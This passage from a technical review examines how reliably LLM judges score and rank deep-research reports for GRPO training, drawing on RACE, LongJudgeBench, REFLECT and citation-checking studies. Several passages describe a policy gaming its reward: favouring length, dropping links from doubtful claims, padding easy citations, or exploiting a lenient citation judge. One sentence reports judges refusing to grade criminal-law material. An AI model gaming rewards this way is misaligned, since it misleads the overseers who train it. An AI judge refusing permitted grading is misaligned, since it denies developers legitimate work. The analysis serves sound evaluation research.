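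A tie on quality becomes more harmful when the reward has other parts. *O-Researcher* (2026), which describes a research agent trained with GRPO, gives report quality a weight of 0.6, tool use 0.2 and formatting 0.2. If four reports tie on quality and tool use but one has a formatting fault, that report gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. These numbers would be the same if formatting had a weight of 0.001, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale. *EFRame* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, warns of the same effect when answers are all correct or all incorrect and only a minor reward for length separates them.

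Developers have several ways to avoid ties. *O-Researcher* uses training questions on which the starting model's performance varied. An algorithm called DAPO discards groups in which every answer got the same score and samples new ones. This wastes little work when answers are short, but discarding a group of research reports wastes dozens of searches and thousands of words. Shao and colleagues change the rubric instead. After each round, they drop the newly generated criteria on which all reports scored the same and keep those on which scores varied most. A model that has seen the latest reports then writes new criteria to replace the dropped ones. This filter could keep some of the least reliable criteria, because scores also vary widely on a criterion that the judge marks almost at random.

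Zhang and colleagues replace scores with ranks. Their judge compares reports in pairs. The best of $N$ reports gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards between them. To reduce the number of comparisons, they first compare every report with one written by always choosing the most likely token, then use the results to seed a knockout tournament. Eight reports need 14 pairings instead of the 28 in a full round robin.

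Ranking reports always gives them different advantages, even when the order is wrong. With four reports, the advantages are always ±1.34 and ±0.45, however much or little the reports differ. A judge that prefers the longest report will still put it first. The method helps only if the judge compares reports more accurately than it scores them. Zhang and colleagues trained much better research agents this way than with ordinary GRPO, but their ranking judge also read the agents' searches and reasoning, so ranking alone may not explain the gain.

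### Ranking similar reports

Training needs a judge that can correctly rank similar reports on the same question, which is harder than ranking whole systems.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 chat prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores came from differences between prompts, which GRPO subtracts before updating the policy. The judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and two thirds of the pairs tied. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

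When the judge compared answers directly, ties on 7,000 pairs fell from 60% to 4%, and choosing the answer it preferred captured 61% of the possible improvement over a random choice, up from 21%. Much of the weakness therefore came from the coarse scores, since the judge could often tell the answers apart. Landesberg tested selection among finished answers and did not train a model, but GRPO also depends on score differences between answers to the same question. Most of the answers came from different models or prompts, so a single policy's answers may be even harder to tell apart.

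*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar gap with five judges and nine systems. The typical judge put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as human voters, but its agreement with them on individual comparisons was weak, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Research reports can be even harder to judge when they are close in quality. Lv and colleagues collected pairs of strong reports on the same question and asked experts which they preferred. A general rubric written by people picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Rubrics generated by a model trained on expert preferences reached 65.7%, and agents trained with them improved more. A reward that does no better than chance on close pairs could teach a weak policy to avoid obvious faults, but would offer little guidance once those faults were gone.

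### Leaving out the division

Several variants of GRPO use the plain difference $A_i=r_i-\mu$, without dividing by the standard deviation. The best known is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers get the same reward. Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong rewards, and other things equal, a group of eight answers split 7 to 1 produces an update about 66% as strong as an even split under GRPO, and 44% as strong without the division.

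For research reports, the change reduces the influence of groups whose scores are nearly equal, where noise is most likely to decide the order. Without any judge error, the best report in a group scored from 0.60 to 0.66 would get an advantage of 0.03, and the best in a group scored from 0.630 to 0.636 would get 0.003. GRPO would give both 1.34. This helps only partly, because noise also spreads the scores. With the random error of 0.02 from before, the closer group's advantages would be almost pure noise but still about 60% as large as the other group's. The change also doesn't correct bias. A length bonus of 0.03 would still reverse the ranking of the original four reports, with advantages half as large as the correct ones.

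*Long-MDR* (2026), which describes a research agent for questions involving images as well as text, leaves out the division to avoid amplifying small fluctuations in the judge's scores. But *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits the division with making updates less variable and training more stable. The division can also matter when the reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to call software tools produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division, averaged over five runs. Its accuracy barely changed, at 30% and 29%. Normalising each reward separately raised correct formatting to 81% and accuracy to 33%, which suggests that removing the division may not be enough for a research agent with separate rewards for quality, citations and format.

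## How often do judges agree with human experts?

A good judge with a detailed rubric prefers the same research report as human experts about 70% of the time, roughly as often as two experts agree with each other. Some studies report agreement above 90%, but on easier questions, such as whether a given fact appears in a list.

### The RACE human study

Du and colleagues compared RACE with human experts on 50 tasks, all in Chinese. For each task, three experts scored the reports written by the Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok agents. More than 70 experts took part, all with master's degrees and knowledge of the relevant field. Each handled at most three tasks and received only basic scoring criteria, to avoid influencing their scores.

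The RACE experts' scores probably contain a fair amount of noise, because the experts spent only about 22 minutes on each report, or an hour and a half per task. Du and colleagues themselves consider 30 to 60 minutes per report necessary for a thorough review. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports, an annotator needed tens of hours to grade a single report.

The main measure is pairwise agreement, the share of report pairs on which the judge and the humans prefer the same report. The study has 300 pairs, six from each set of four reports. The table includes versions of RACE with one component removed or replaced.

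| Method | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| RACE, complete | 71.33% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every question | 68.33% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.56% |
| Plain prompt | 58.89% |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% |

Giving the judge a list of criteria seems to account for most of the gain over the plain prompt. Even a general list, used with a reference report, beats the plain prompt by more than nine points.

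The four models tested as judges agreed with human experts at similar rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 71.33%, o4-mini 70.89%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.78% and o3 68.11%. Their costs differed much more, from $0.04 per query for o4-mini to $0.47 for Claude. Switching from Gemini to o4-mini would cut the earlier $16,000 estimate for grading a training run to about $4,900 and lower agreement by less than half a percentage point.

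### Does the judge beat the experts?

RACE's agreement rate of 71.33% is higher than the experts' 68.44%, which Du and colleagues present as a sign that the method is reliable. But the difference is small, and what it means depends on how they calculated the two figures.

The study's appendix defines agreement as the share of the 300 pairs on which the judge's preference matches the one implied by the three experts' average score. Under that definition, every percentage should correspond to a whole number of pairs, but 58.89% of 300 is 176.67. All the percentages fit multiples of 1/900 instead, most likely because the study compared the judge with each of the three experts separately, although averaging three runs of the judge would produce the same pattern.

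With 900 independent comparisons, the standard error of RACE's figure would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7133\times 0.2867}{900}}\approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because each task supplies 18 comparisons that share the same four reports and three experts. If outcomes within a task have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error rises to about 2.5 points. A lead of 2.9 points could easily be luck.

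A simple model shows what the lead would mean if it were real. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 68.44% gives $p\approx 0.80$, so even a perfect judge would match an individual expert on only 80% of pairs, because the expert is wrong on the rest. A judge that picked the better report 85% of the time would match an expert on 71% of pairs. On this reading, RACE is slightly more accurate than one expert.

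The conclusion reverses if the study used the appendix's definition. The majority of three such experts is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, or about 90%. A judge exactly as accurate as one expert would match that majority about 74% of the time, so 71% would make RACE slightly worse than one expert. The model is crude, since experts also disagree because they value different things, but it shows that the result depends heavily on whether the judge is compared with individual experts or with a panel's majority.

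*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Fifty participants each compared one pair of reports from an automated research system, with five participants per pair. The judge matched an individual participant 68% of the time, while two participants matched each other 58% of the time. By the formula above, 58% agreement corresponds to $p=0.7$, so a perfect judge would match an individual 70% of the time. The judge's score is close to this limit, but with only 10 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 54% to 80%. Both studies are consistent with a judge about as good as one expert, but neither shows that it is better.

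### High correlations from few data points

RACE's correlation of 99.54% with the experts is based on only four points, the average scores of the four agents. Two of these agents were clearly stronger than the other two, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. A judge that gave Gemini and OpenAI one score and Perplexity and Grok a lower one would still have a correlation of 96% with RACE's published averages. The plain prompt did almost as well as RACE, and RACE without weights reached 99.69%, slightly higher than the complete method.

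Du and colleagues also calculated correlations within each task, which come closer to what training requires. The average was 0.60 for RACE and 0.40 for the plain prompt. These figures leave out 13 of the 50 tasks, those on which the experts' scores were least consistent. The filter uses the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_B$ measures how far the reports' average scores differ, $MS_W$ measures how far the experts differ on the same report, and $k=3$ is the number of experts. A negative value means that disagreement about individual reports outweighs the differences between reports.

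Removing these tasks is reasonable when the comparison needs a usable human standard, but it makes the sample easier, and a quarter of the questions is a lot to remove. During training, the policy would still receive rewards on such questions, even though the experts' scores give little indication of which report is better. The pairwise agreement of 71.33% includes all 50 tasks.

### LongJudgeBench

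*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a much wider range of long documents. The documents in its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, average about 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 in earlier tests of judges.

The benchmark has 1,944 test items from six datasets. Two contain research reports, and the other four cover scientific surveys, creative writing, insight in medical reviews, and checking long solutions against a known answer. Human judgments are the standard for all six. Chen and colleagues tested eight judge configurations: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. They tested each judge in four settings: with only the question and the document, with a rubric added, with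 reference material added, and with both added. The creative-writing dataset had no suitable references, so it was tested only in the first two settings.

One research dataset contains the 200 reports and expert scores from the RACE study. The other, RealDeepResearch, is new and has 640 documents on 40 tasks, 29 in Chinese and 11 in English. Four AI systems each answered four versions of every task. One version was clear, one weakened some requirements, one gave no clear standard of quality, and one contained misleading signs of authority and hidden logical flaws.

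Two people scored each RealDeepResearch document for logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias, and a third stepped in when they disagreed widely. The documents kept their original tables, figures and layout.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the eight judges. Here accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference matched the one implied by the average human score.

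| What the judge received | DeepResearch Bench | RealDeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Question and report only | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Rubric added | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Reference added | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Both added | 0.70 | 0.47 |

On the DeepResearch Bench reports, a rubric mattered more than the choice of judge. With a rubric, all eight judges scored between 0.69 and 0.72. GPT-4o-mini, an older and much weaker model than the others, rose from 0.38 to 0.69. GPT-5.2 scored 0.71 on these reports, although it had one of the lowest averages across the whole benchmark.

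These accuracies are multiples of 1/300, as expected when the standard is the experts' average. By the rough calculation above, one expert would score about 0.74 on this measure. The judges with rubrics therefore score slightly below a single expert, although a difference of a few points could be noise.

### Ties and the level of chance

Chen and colleagues compare their results with a chance level of 0.5, which is too high for judges that often give tied scores. They count a judgment as correct only if it matches the human preference, so a tie counts as wrong when the humans prefer one of the two reports. *DEER* also requires a match on ties.

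Suppose a judge ties on a share $t$ of pairs, the humans tie on a share $h$, and the judge's answers are random. Its expected accuracy is

$$th+\frac{(1-t)(1-h)}{2}$$

Chance accuracy is 0.5 if neither the judge nor the humans ever declare a tie. It falls below 0.5 if the judge sometimes ties and the humans tie on less than a third of pairs. If the judge ties on 30% of pairs and the humans on 5%, chance accuracy is about 0.35, so an accuracy of 0.42 on RealDeepResearch could be better than guessing.

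The rank correlations support the same conclusion. They measure how closely a judge's ordering of the documents on a task matches the humans' ordering, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. Every judge had a positive correlation on RealDeepResearch. GPT-4o-mini with a rubric had the lowest accuracy of the eight judges, 0.35, but the highest rank correlation, 0.38. Frequent ties would explain this, because they lower a judge's accuracy more than its rank correlation.

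Rubrics probably raise accuracy partly by breaking ties, since two reports seldom get the same total when many criterion scores are added up. They also seem to improve how judges order the reports. On the DeepResearch Bench reports, the average rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.49 when the judges got a rubric. On RealDeepResearch it rose only from 0.29 to 0.32, so ties don't fully explain the gap between the two datasets.

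### Why the new reports were harder

Much of RealDeepResearch's difficulty may come from having judges score different qualities than DeepResearch Bench does. The human scores for DeepResearch Bench cover the same four dimensions as RACE, while those for RealDeepResearch leave out coverage and give a large role to layout and bias. A judge that reads only text may miss problems with figures and page design. Some of the documents also answer questions with built-in logical flaws, which judges may be poor at noticing.

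Part of the shortfall comes from cases the judges never graded, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Some judges refused to grade material on criminal law, mainly in RealDeepResearch, and some inputs exceeded a model's length limit. In tests of four strong judges without rubrics or references, accuracy on RealDeepResearch generally fell from the shortest quarter of documents to the longest, while on the DeepResearch Bench reports it was highest in the second-shortest quarter.

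The human ratings may also be flawed. The annotators' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, so the two usually rated the documents similarly. But the whole exercise cost about $2,260 for at least 1,280 ratings, or less than $2 each, and the documents typically ran to nearly 10,000 tokens, so the annotators may have read quickly and relied on features that are easy to see.

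A judge that lacks knowledge of the subject can miss that a report is mostly about the wrong topic. In one case, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a recent method for connecting AI models to outside tools. The report spent most of its 14,000 tokens on how Anthropic's Messages API sends a model's answer piece by piece, which is a different technology. The judge, Qwen3-Max, treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37.

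In training, this judge would probably reward the wrong report, because a judge that can't tell the two technologies apart has no basis for giving a higher score to a report about the right one. A gap of 3.5 points would do no harm if the judge overscored every report on the question by the same amount.

### References and thinking mode

Reference material raised average accuracy over the full benchmark more than rubrics did, but mostly because of one dataset. In that dataset, judges check solutions against a known answer, and their average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.82 when they could see the answer. This increase accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gain from references on the datasets tested both with and without them.

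Research reports have no single correct answer. References still helped judges agree with human experts on the DeepResearch Bench reports, though only half as much as rubrics did, and they made almost no difference on RealDeepResearch. Using a reference and a rubric together was no better than using a rubric alone, possibly because the extra text draws attention away from the report being graded.

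Thinking mode also had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on RealDeepResearch from 0.38 to 0.46 but barely changed it on DeepResearch Bench, from 0.63 to 0.62. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.53, with large losses on the scientific surveys. The test covered only one mid-sized model, so it is weak evidence about stronger reasoning models. It suggests that developers should test thinking mode on the kind of reports they want to judge before paying for the extra computation.

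### Why agreement ranges from 61% to 97.5%

Other studies gave their judges and annotators different tasks. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), they ranked three reports. In *ResearchRubrics*, they gave verdicts on single criteria. In *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks inside companies that is distinct from *DRBench Pro*, they decided whether a finding in a report matched an item on a list. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people saw the judge's scores and said whether they were reasonable.

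| Study | Question | Reported agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Which of two reports is better? | 71% | 50% |
| Fan and colleagues | How do three reports rank? | 61% | 17% or 33% |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Does the report meet this criterion? | F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 | about 0.5 |
| *DRBench* | Is this finding on the list? | 91% | about 73% |
| Shi and colleagues | Is the judge's score reasonable? | 97.5% | no clear baseline |

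Matching a complete ranking of three reports is much harder than matching a single preference, because there are six possible orders. If the 61% match in the study by Fan and colleagues refers to complete rankings, and every mismatch came from swapping two neighbouring reports, agreement on pairs would be 87%. But the 61% could also refer to individual positions. The exact figure, 61.11%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of the study's 120 questions, though it does fit 360 comparisons. These could be 120 rankings from each of three experts, where guessing would match 17%, or the 360 individual positions in 120 rankings, where guessing would match 33% and the result would be less impressive.

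Fan and colleagues had also adjusted the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' scores on 120 reports. The ranking test used new reports on the same 120 questions, so it may overstate how well the judge agrees with experts. Even after the adjustment, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The overall quality scores of the best and worst of four commercial agents differed by only 0.61. An average over 100 reports can reveal a gap that small, but the score of one report can't reliably.

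*DRBench* poses a narrower question with a more definite answer. Four people decided whether each of 264 findings appeared on a list of expected findings, and they agreed with the judge more than 91% of the time. Most findings probably had no match, which makes high agreement easy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.683 implies that chance would produce about 73% agreement. If ties are rare, RACE's 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43, and the experts' 68% to 0.37. Matching findings is still the easier task, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

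Shi and colleagues asked an even easier question. Five annotators saw the judge's scores and reasoning for 254 criteria in 10 cases and marked each judgment reasonable or unreasonable. They approved 1,238 of 1,270 judgments. Someone who would have given a report a 6 might accept a well-argued 8, and might not think of a 6 after seeing the 8. Such approval can't show that the judge ranks two reports correctly, because a small change in either score could reverse their order and still look reasonable.

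Agreement between the annotators was 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, another measure corrected for chance. When nearly all the answers are the same, AC1 stays high but kappa can fall sharply, and the published counts imply a kappa below 0.1 for the same data. The annotators made only 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria, so they almost never objected to the same score. The study shows that readers seldom think the judge's explanations are wrong, but it offers little evidence that readers can identify the bad ones.

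### Verdicts on single criteria

*ResearchRubrics* tested a setup closer to a checklist reward. Nine human annotators marked criteria for 303 reports, and three judges did the same. The study measured agreement with macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the humans agreed when the judge gave that verdict with how often the judge agreed when the humans gave it. Macro F1 averages these scores across verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

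The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the judge and the research agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge of two of the three agents' reports, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge of the third's. The best human agreement was at least 12 points higher, which suggests that judges could still improve on single criteria.

Adding a third verdict, "partially satisfied", reduced the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this drop is expected, because guessing scores about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.5 with two. The rest probably comes from the unclear boundary between partial and full satisfaction. Huang and colleagues found the same advantage for yes-or-no scoring with all three of their judges, using 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts. A reward with partial credit can distinguish between more reports, but these results suggest the added distinctions are less reliable.

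The wording of the criteria also made a large difference. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with more qualifications and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The longer wording may have changed what the criteria required. This result is a reason for caution when developers use models to expand rubrics for thousands of training questions, but it doesn't rule out all model-written criteria. RACE also uses them, and it agreed with experts much better than the plain prompt did.

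### Which qualities judges assess best

Judges tend to agree with people more on definite faults and facts than on insight. *Mind2Report* (2026), which describes an agent for commercial reports, compared scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro with expert ratings. The judge's scores for hallucination, or unsupported content, correlated at −0.83 with experts' ratings of reliability, a negative figure because more hallucination means lower reliability. Its scores for structure correlated at 0.62 with experts' ratings of quality.

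Fan and colleagues found the smallest average error on redundancy, at 0.31 points out of 4, compared with 0.72 for quality. However, commercial agents' redundancy scores lay between 3.15 and 3.71, so a judge that gave every report 3.5 might also have a small average error.

LongJudgeBench uses medical reviews to test how well judges assess insight alone. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared pairs of reviews for analytical depth and key findings. The model judges' accuracy averaged 0.50 overall, and it fell from 0.52 without a rubric to 0.48 with one. On the scientific surveys, rubrics raised accuracy on structure from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered accuracy on content from 0.58 to 0.49. Criteria seem to help most when they describe something the judge can find in the text, and less when the judge has to know the field.

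Agreement also depends on how well the human graders know the subject. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge with "near-experts", whose expertise matched the question loosely, and "deep experts", whose expertise matched it closely. The judge's agreement on whether an answer was relevant was higher with the deep experts (54.7% against 43.3%), but its scores correlated consistently better with those of the near-experts. When the deep experts reviewed their disagreements with the judge about relevance, they generally considered these matters of opinion and did not switch to the judge's answer. High agreement with people who have general knowledge of a field may therefore overstate how well a judge reflects specialists' views.

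## Can a judge tell whether a report is sound and its sources support it?

A judge that reads only the report can assess its coverage and style but can't check its claims against their sources. When researchers planted errors in reports, even the best judges lowered the score less than half the time. Judges that also receive the cited pages are much better at spotting unsupported claims. Some developers now include checks against sources in the training reward, although these checks are expensive and don't cover all of the research.

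A judge's agreement with experts is weak evidence that it catches such errors, because an expert who spends 22 minutes on a report probably opens few of its links. A RACE judge can't open any, because RACE deletes them before the judge reads the report.

A report can score well on quality and poorly on sourcing. In *DEER*, GPT-5 without web search outscored OpenAI's research agent on all five dimensions of report quality, including analytical soundness (6.18 against 5.29 out of 10). On information integrity, which covers whether sources support the claims, GPT-5 scored 2.11 and the research agent 7.14. GPT-5's reports may have been better written, since material from many sources can make an argument less clear. But a reward based only on the quality dimensions would have favoured the model that did not search the web.

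### Planting one error at a time

To test whether judges react to errors, researchers need reports with known errors. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces REFLECT, a benchmark of 472 pairs, each with a good original and a copy with one planted error. The error is in the final report in 200 pairs and in the record of the agent's reasoning and searches in the other 272. The material comes from DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and the English tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*.

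For each pair, the researchers chose a type of error and a place to put it, and checked that the original didn't have that error there. The original could contain other mistakes, because the copy would share them. A language model then rewrote the chosen passage to add the error, keeping it fluent and leaving everything else unchanged. Automatic filters removed failed edits, and two annotators then confirmed that only the copy contained the intended error and that the edit had caused no other major problem. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86.

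Some of the edits are tiny. One swaps two citation numbers, so that each claim points to the other's source. Another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound. A third changes a report on routing delivery vehicles so that it recommends each of two traffic models for the conditions that suit the other.

The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. Among the 14 judges, the highest overall success rates were 45.7% for errors in reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5% for errors in tool use and 47.5% for errors in the final report (both GPT-5.3-Codex). Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 4.5% of final-report errors.

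The next table shows success rates on final reports for six of the stronger judges, by type of error. Relevance errors are missing topics and digressions. Faithfulness errors are wrong citations, missing evidence and invented facts. Expression errors are problems with language, and synthesis errors are contradictions and gaps in the argument.

| Judge | Relevance | Faithfulness | Expression | Synthesis | All |
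|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.7% | 51.8% | 43.3% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.3% | 65.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 58.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.3% | 26.7% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.1% | 23.3% | 31.0% | 32.5% |

Five of the six did best on synthesis, perhaps because a contradiction is visible in the text itself. But there are only 29 synthesis pairs, so each one moves the score by more than three percentage points.

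Judges still often failed when they could see the search record. When the agent's reasoning omitted or fabricated evidence, the best judge succeeded on 38.0% of pairs. When the agent credited a claim to the wrong source or invented something that no tool had returned, the best result was 51.9%. Judges were better at noticing that an agent had used the wrong tool, and GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 such pairs.

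### Ties count as failures

REFLECT counts ties as failures, as LongJudgeBench does, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge prefers the damaged version. A judge could score 47.5% by tying on 5% of pairs and guessing on the rest, or by tying on half the pairs and getting 95% of the others right. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, so it almost certainly gave both versions the same score in most of them.

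Coarse scales make ties likely. The rubric for whole search records has four dimensions, each scored as a whole number from 1 to 5, so only 17 averages are possible. A judge may also notice an error but consider it too small to affect the grade. One edit in REFLECT changes "admits" to "admit" in a single sentence, and many experts would probably give both versions the same mark. The benchmark is therefore a stricter test than one that only asks judges to find the error.

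In training, a judge that scores a sound report and a flawed one equally does less harm than one that prefers the flawed report, which would reward the error. But if the judge mostly gives ties, the policy could still become careless about sources, because searching for better evidence would bring no extra reward.

### Scoring a report in parts

Judges do better when they score a short passage instead of the whole report. This table compares their success rates on final reports, with a rubric in both cases.

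| Judge | Whole report | Single passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% |

A judge's performance also depends on the rubric. Without one, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on only 23.2% of single passages. On search records, rubrics had mixed effects and sometimes made weaker judges worse, possibly because these judges had to follow evidence across many steps while scoring several qualities at once.

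The passage test is easier than real grading because the judge is given the passage that contains the error. A developer doesn't know where the errors are, so the judge has to score every passage and combine the results. Suppose a report has 30 passages, an error lowers the score of one of them by a full point, and every passage score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Comparing scores for the damaged passage alone would rank the original report above the damaged one 99% of the time, but comparing averages over all 30 passages would do so only about 67% of the time, because the error lowers the average by just 0.03.

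Scoring a report in parts also makes it harder to notice problems that depend on context. When judges had the whole text, they were better at noticing both digressions and reflection that adds nothing to the research.

In *Time to REFLECT*, the judge was most accurate when it saw both versions together, compared them again in a second run with their order swapped, and reasoned in writing before choosing. These settings were also among the most expensive to run. Their advantage may shrink in training, because the two versions in REFLECT differ in only one passage, which makes the difference easy to spot, whereas two reports by the same policy usually differ in almost every sentence.

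Success rates also fell, especially on search records, when a judge had to score the original above four to seven damaged versions.

### Giving the judge the cited pages

*DeepResearch Bench* checks citations separately, using a method called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). A judge first extracts each cited statement and its link. If several statements make the same point and cite the same page, FACT keeps only one. A program then downloads the page's text, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement.

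FACT measures citation accuracy and effective citations. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's statements that their sources support, averaged across reports. Effective citations is the average number of supported statements per report.

| Agent (2025 version) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 |
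| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Neither citation accuracy nor the number of effective citations would be a safe reward by itself. A policy could raise its accuracy by removing the links from doubtful claims, since FACT ignores uncited statements. It could raise its number of effective citations by adding unnecessary facts that are easy to source.

Du and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 100 randomly chosen statements. The judge agreed with people on 96% of the statements they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than the stronger model used for RACE and was about as accurate on this test. But the sample is small. If 25 of the 100 statements were unsupported, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% figure would run from about 74% to 99%.

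A judge sometimes can't retrieve a cited source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a first automatic check matched human labels on only 46% of a sample. It couldn't distinguish a source that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases, and it couldn't assess whether a real work supported the claim. A language model with web search then rechecked the 31,980 citations that the first check had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. A reward that treats every failed lookup as a fabrication would discourage a model from citing books, paywalled journals and other sources that are hard to access.

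### How strong a citation judge must be

Checking a statement against one page is much narrower than grading a report, so a cheap model might be good enough. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight judges. They took sourced overviews of 25 topics, from black holes to Bhutanese music, and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that calls it infinite, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

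This produced 624 claim-source pairs. Six language models judged each pair for relevance and support, and a person reviewed all 1,248 decisions, including the 378 on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79% of the sources were relevant but only 18% supported the claim. The planted errors can't account for all the unsupported claims. If about 40% of the claims were unaltered, at least half of those had a source that didn't support them.

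Price was a poor predictor of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, but their F1 scores for supported claims were 0.750 and 0.649, with overlapping confidence intervals. The inexpensive GPT-5-mini scored highest of the eight models on relevance, at 0.908.

Similar F1 scores can conceal very different mistakes. The following counts for two cheap judges come from the published error rates and F1 scores.

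| Judge | F1 on support | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 of 115 (18%) | about 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 of 115 (47%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |

In Leung and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS erred mainly by rejecting good citations, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected good citations and accepted bad ones at similar rates. Their conclusion that judges err mainly by rejecting good citations therefore does not hold for GPT-5.4-mini.

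Both judges would still reward better sourcing. Replacing an unsupported citation with a supported one raises the chance of a pass by about 68 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini and 51 with GPT-OSS. The strict judge gives a weaker signal and, as Leung and colleagues warn, could teach a policy to hedge or cite less. The lenient judge is risky if it consistently accepts the same kinds of bad citation, because the policy can learn to produce them. Across the eight judges, detection was lowest, at about 86%, for claims that credited the wrong person, understated a fact or mixed truth with error, and close to 100% for claims that directly contradicted the source.

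These results come from one artificial document, and two of the tested judges also helped produce the labels. On the 115 support decisions where the labelling models disagreed, each model matched the human verdict only 43 to 67% of the time, so a single judge is unreliable on hard cases.

Research agents may produce more of these cases as they search more. Leung and colleagues cite a test of 14 models by Onweller and colleagues in which factual support fell by about 42% as tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

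### Claims without a citation

Most citation checks skip any sentence without a link, but a report often cites a source once and relies on it for several paragraphs. *DEER* handles this by tracing each claim back to the earlier sentences it depends on. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of sources cited in sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it relies on, then the judge checks the claim against

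$$V(s_i)=C(s_i)\cup\bigcup_{k\in R(s_i)}C(s_k)$$

Suppose a report on Lew Grade cites a biography for a film's budget and later calls the film his most expensive project. The later claim has no link, but the judge can check it against the biography.

The method first sorts claims into six types and checks only those with a citation or with support elsewhere in the report. This sorting is its weak point, because the method never checks a claim that it misclassifies as needing no evidence. GPT-5-mini found about 92% of the claims that people had identified, but its F1 for assigning them to the right type was only 69%.

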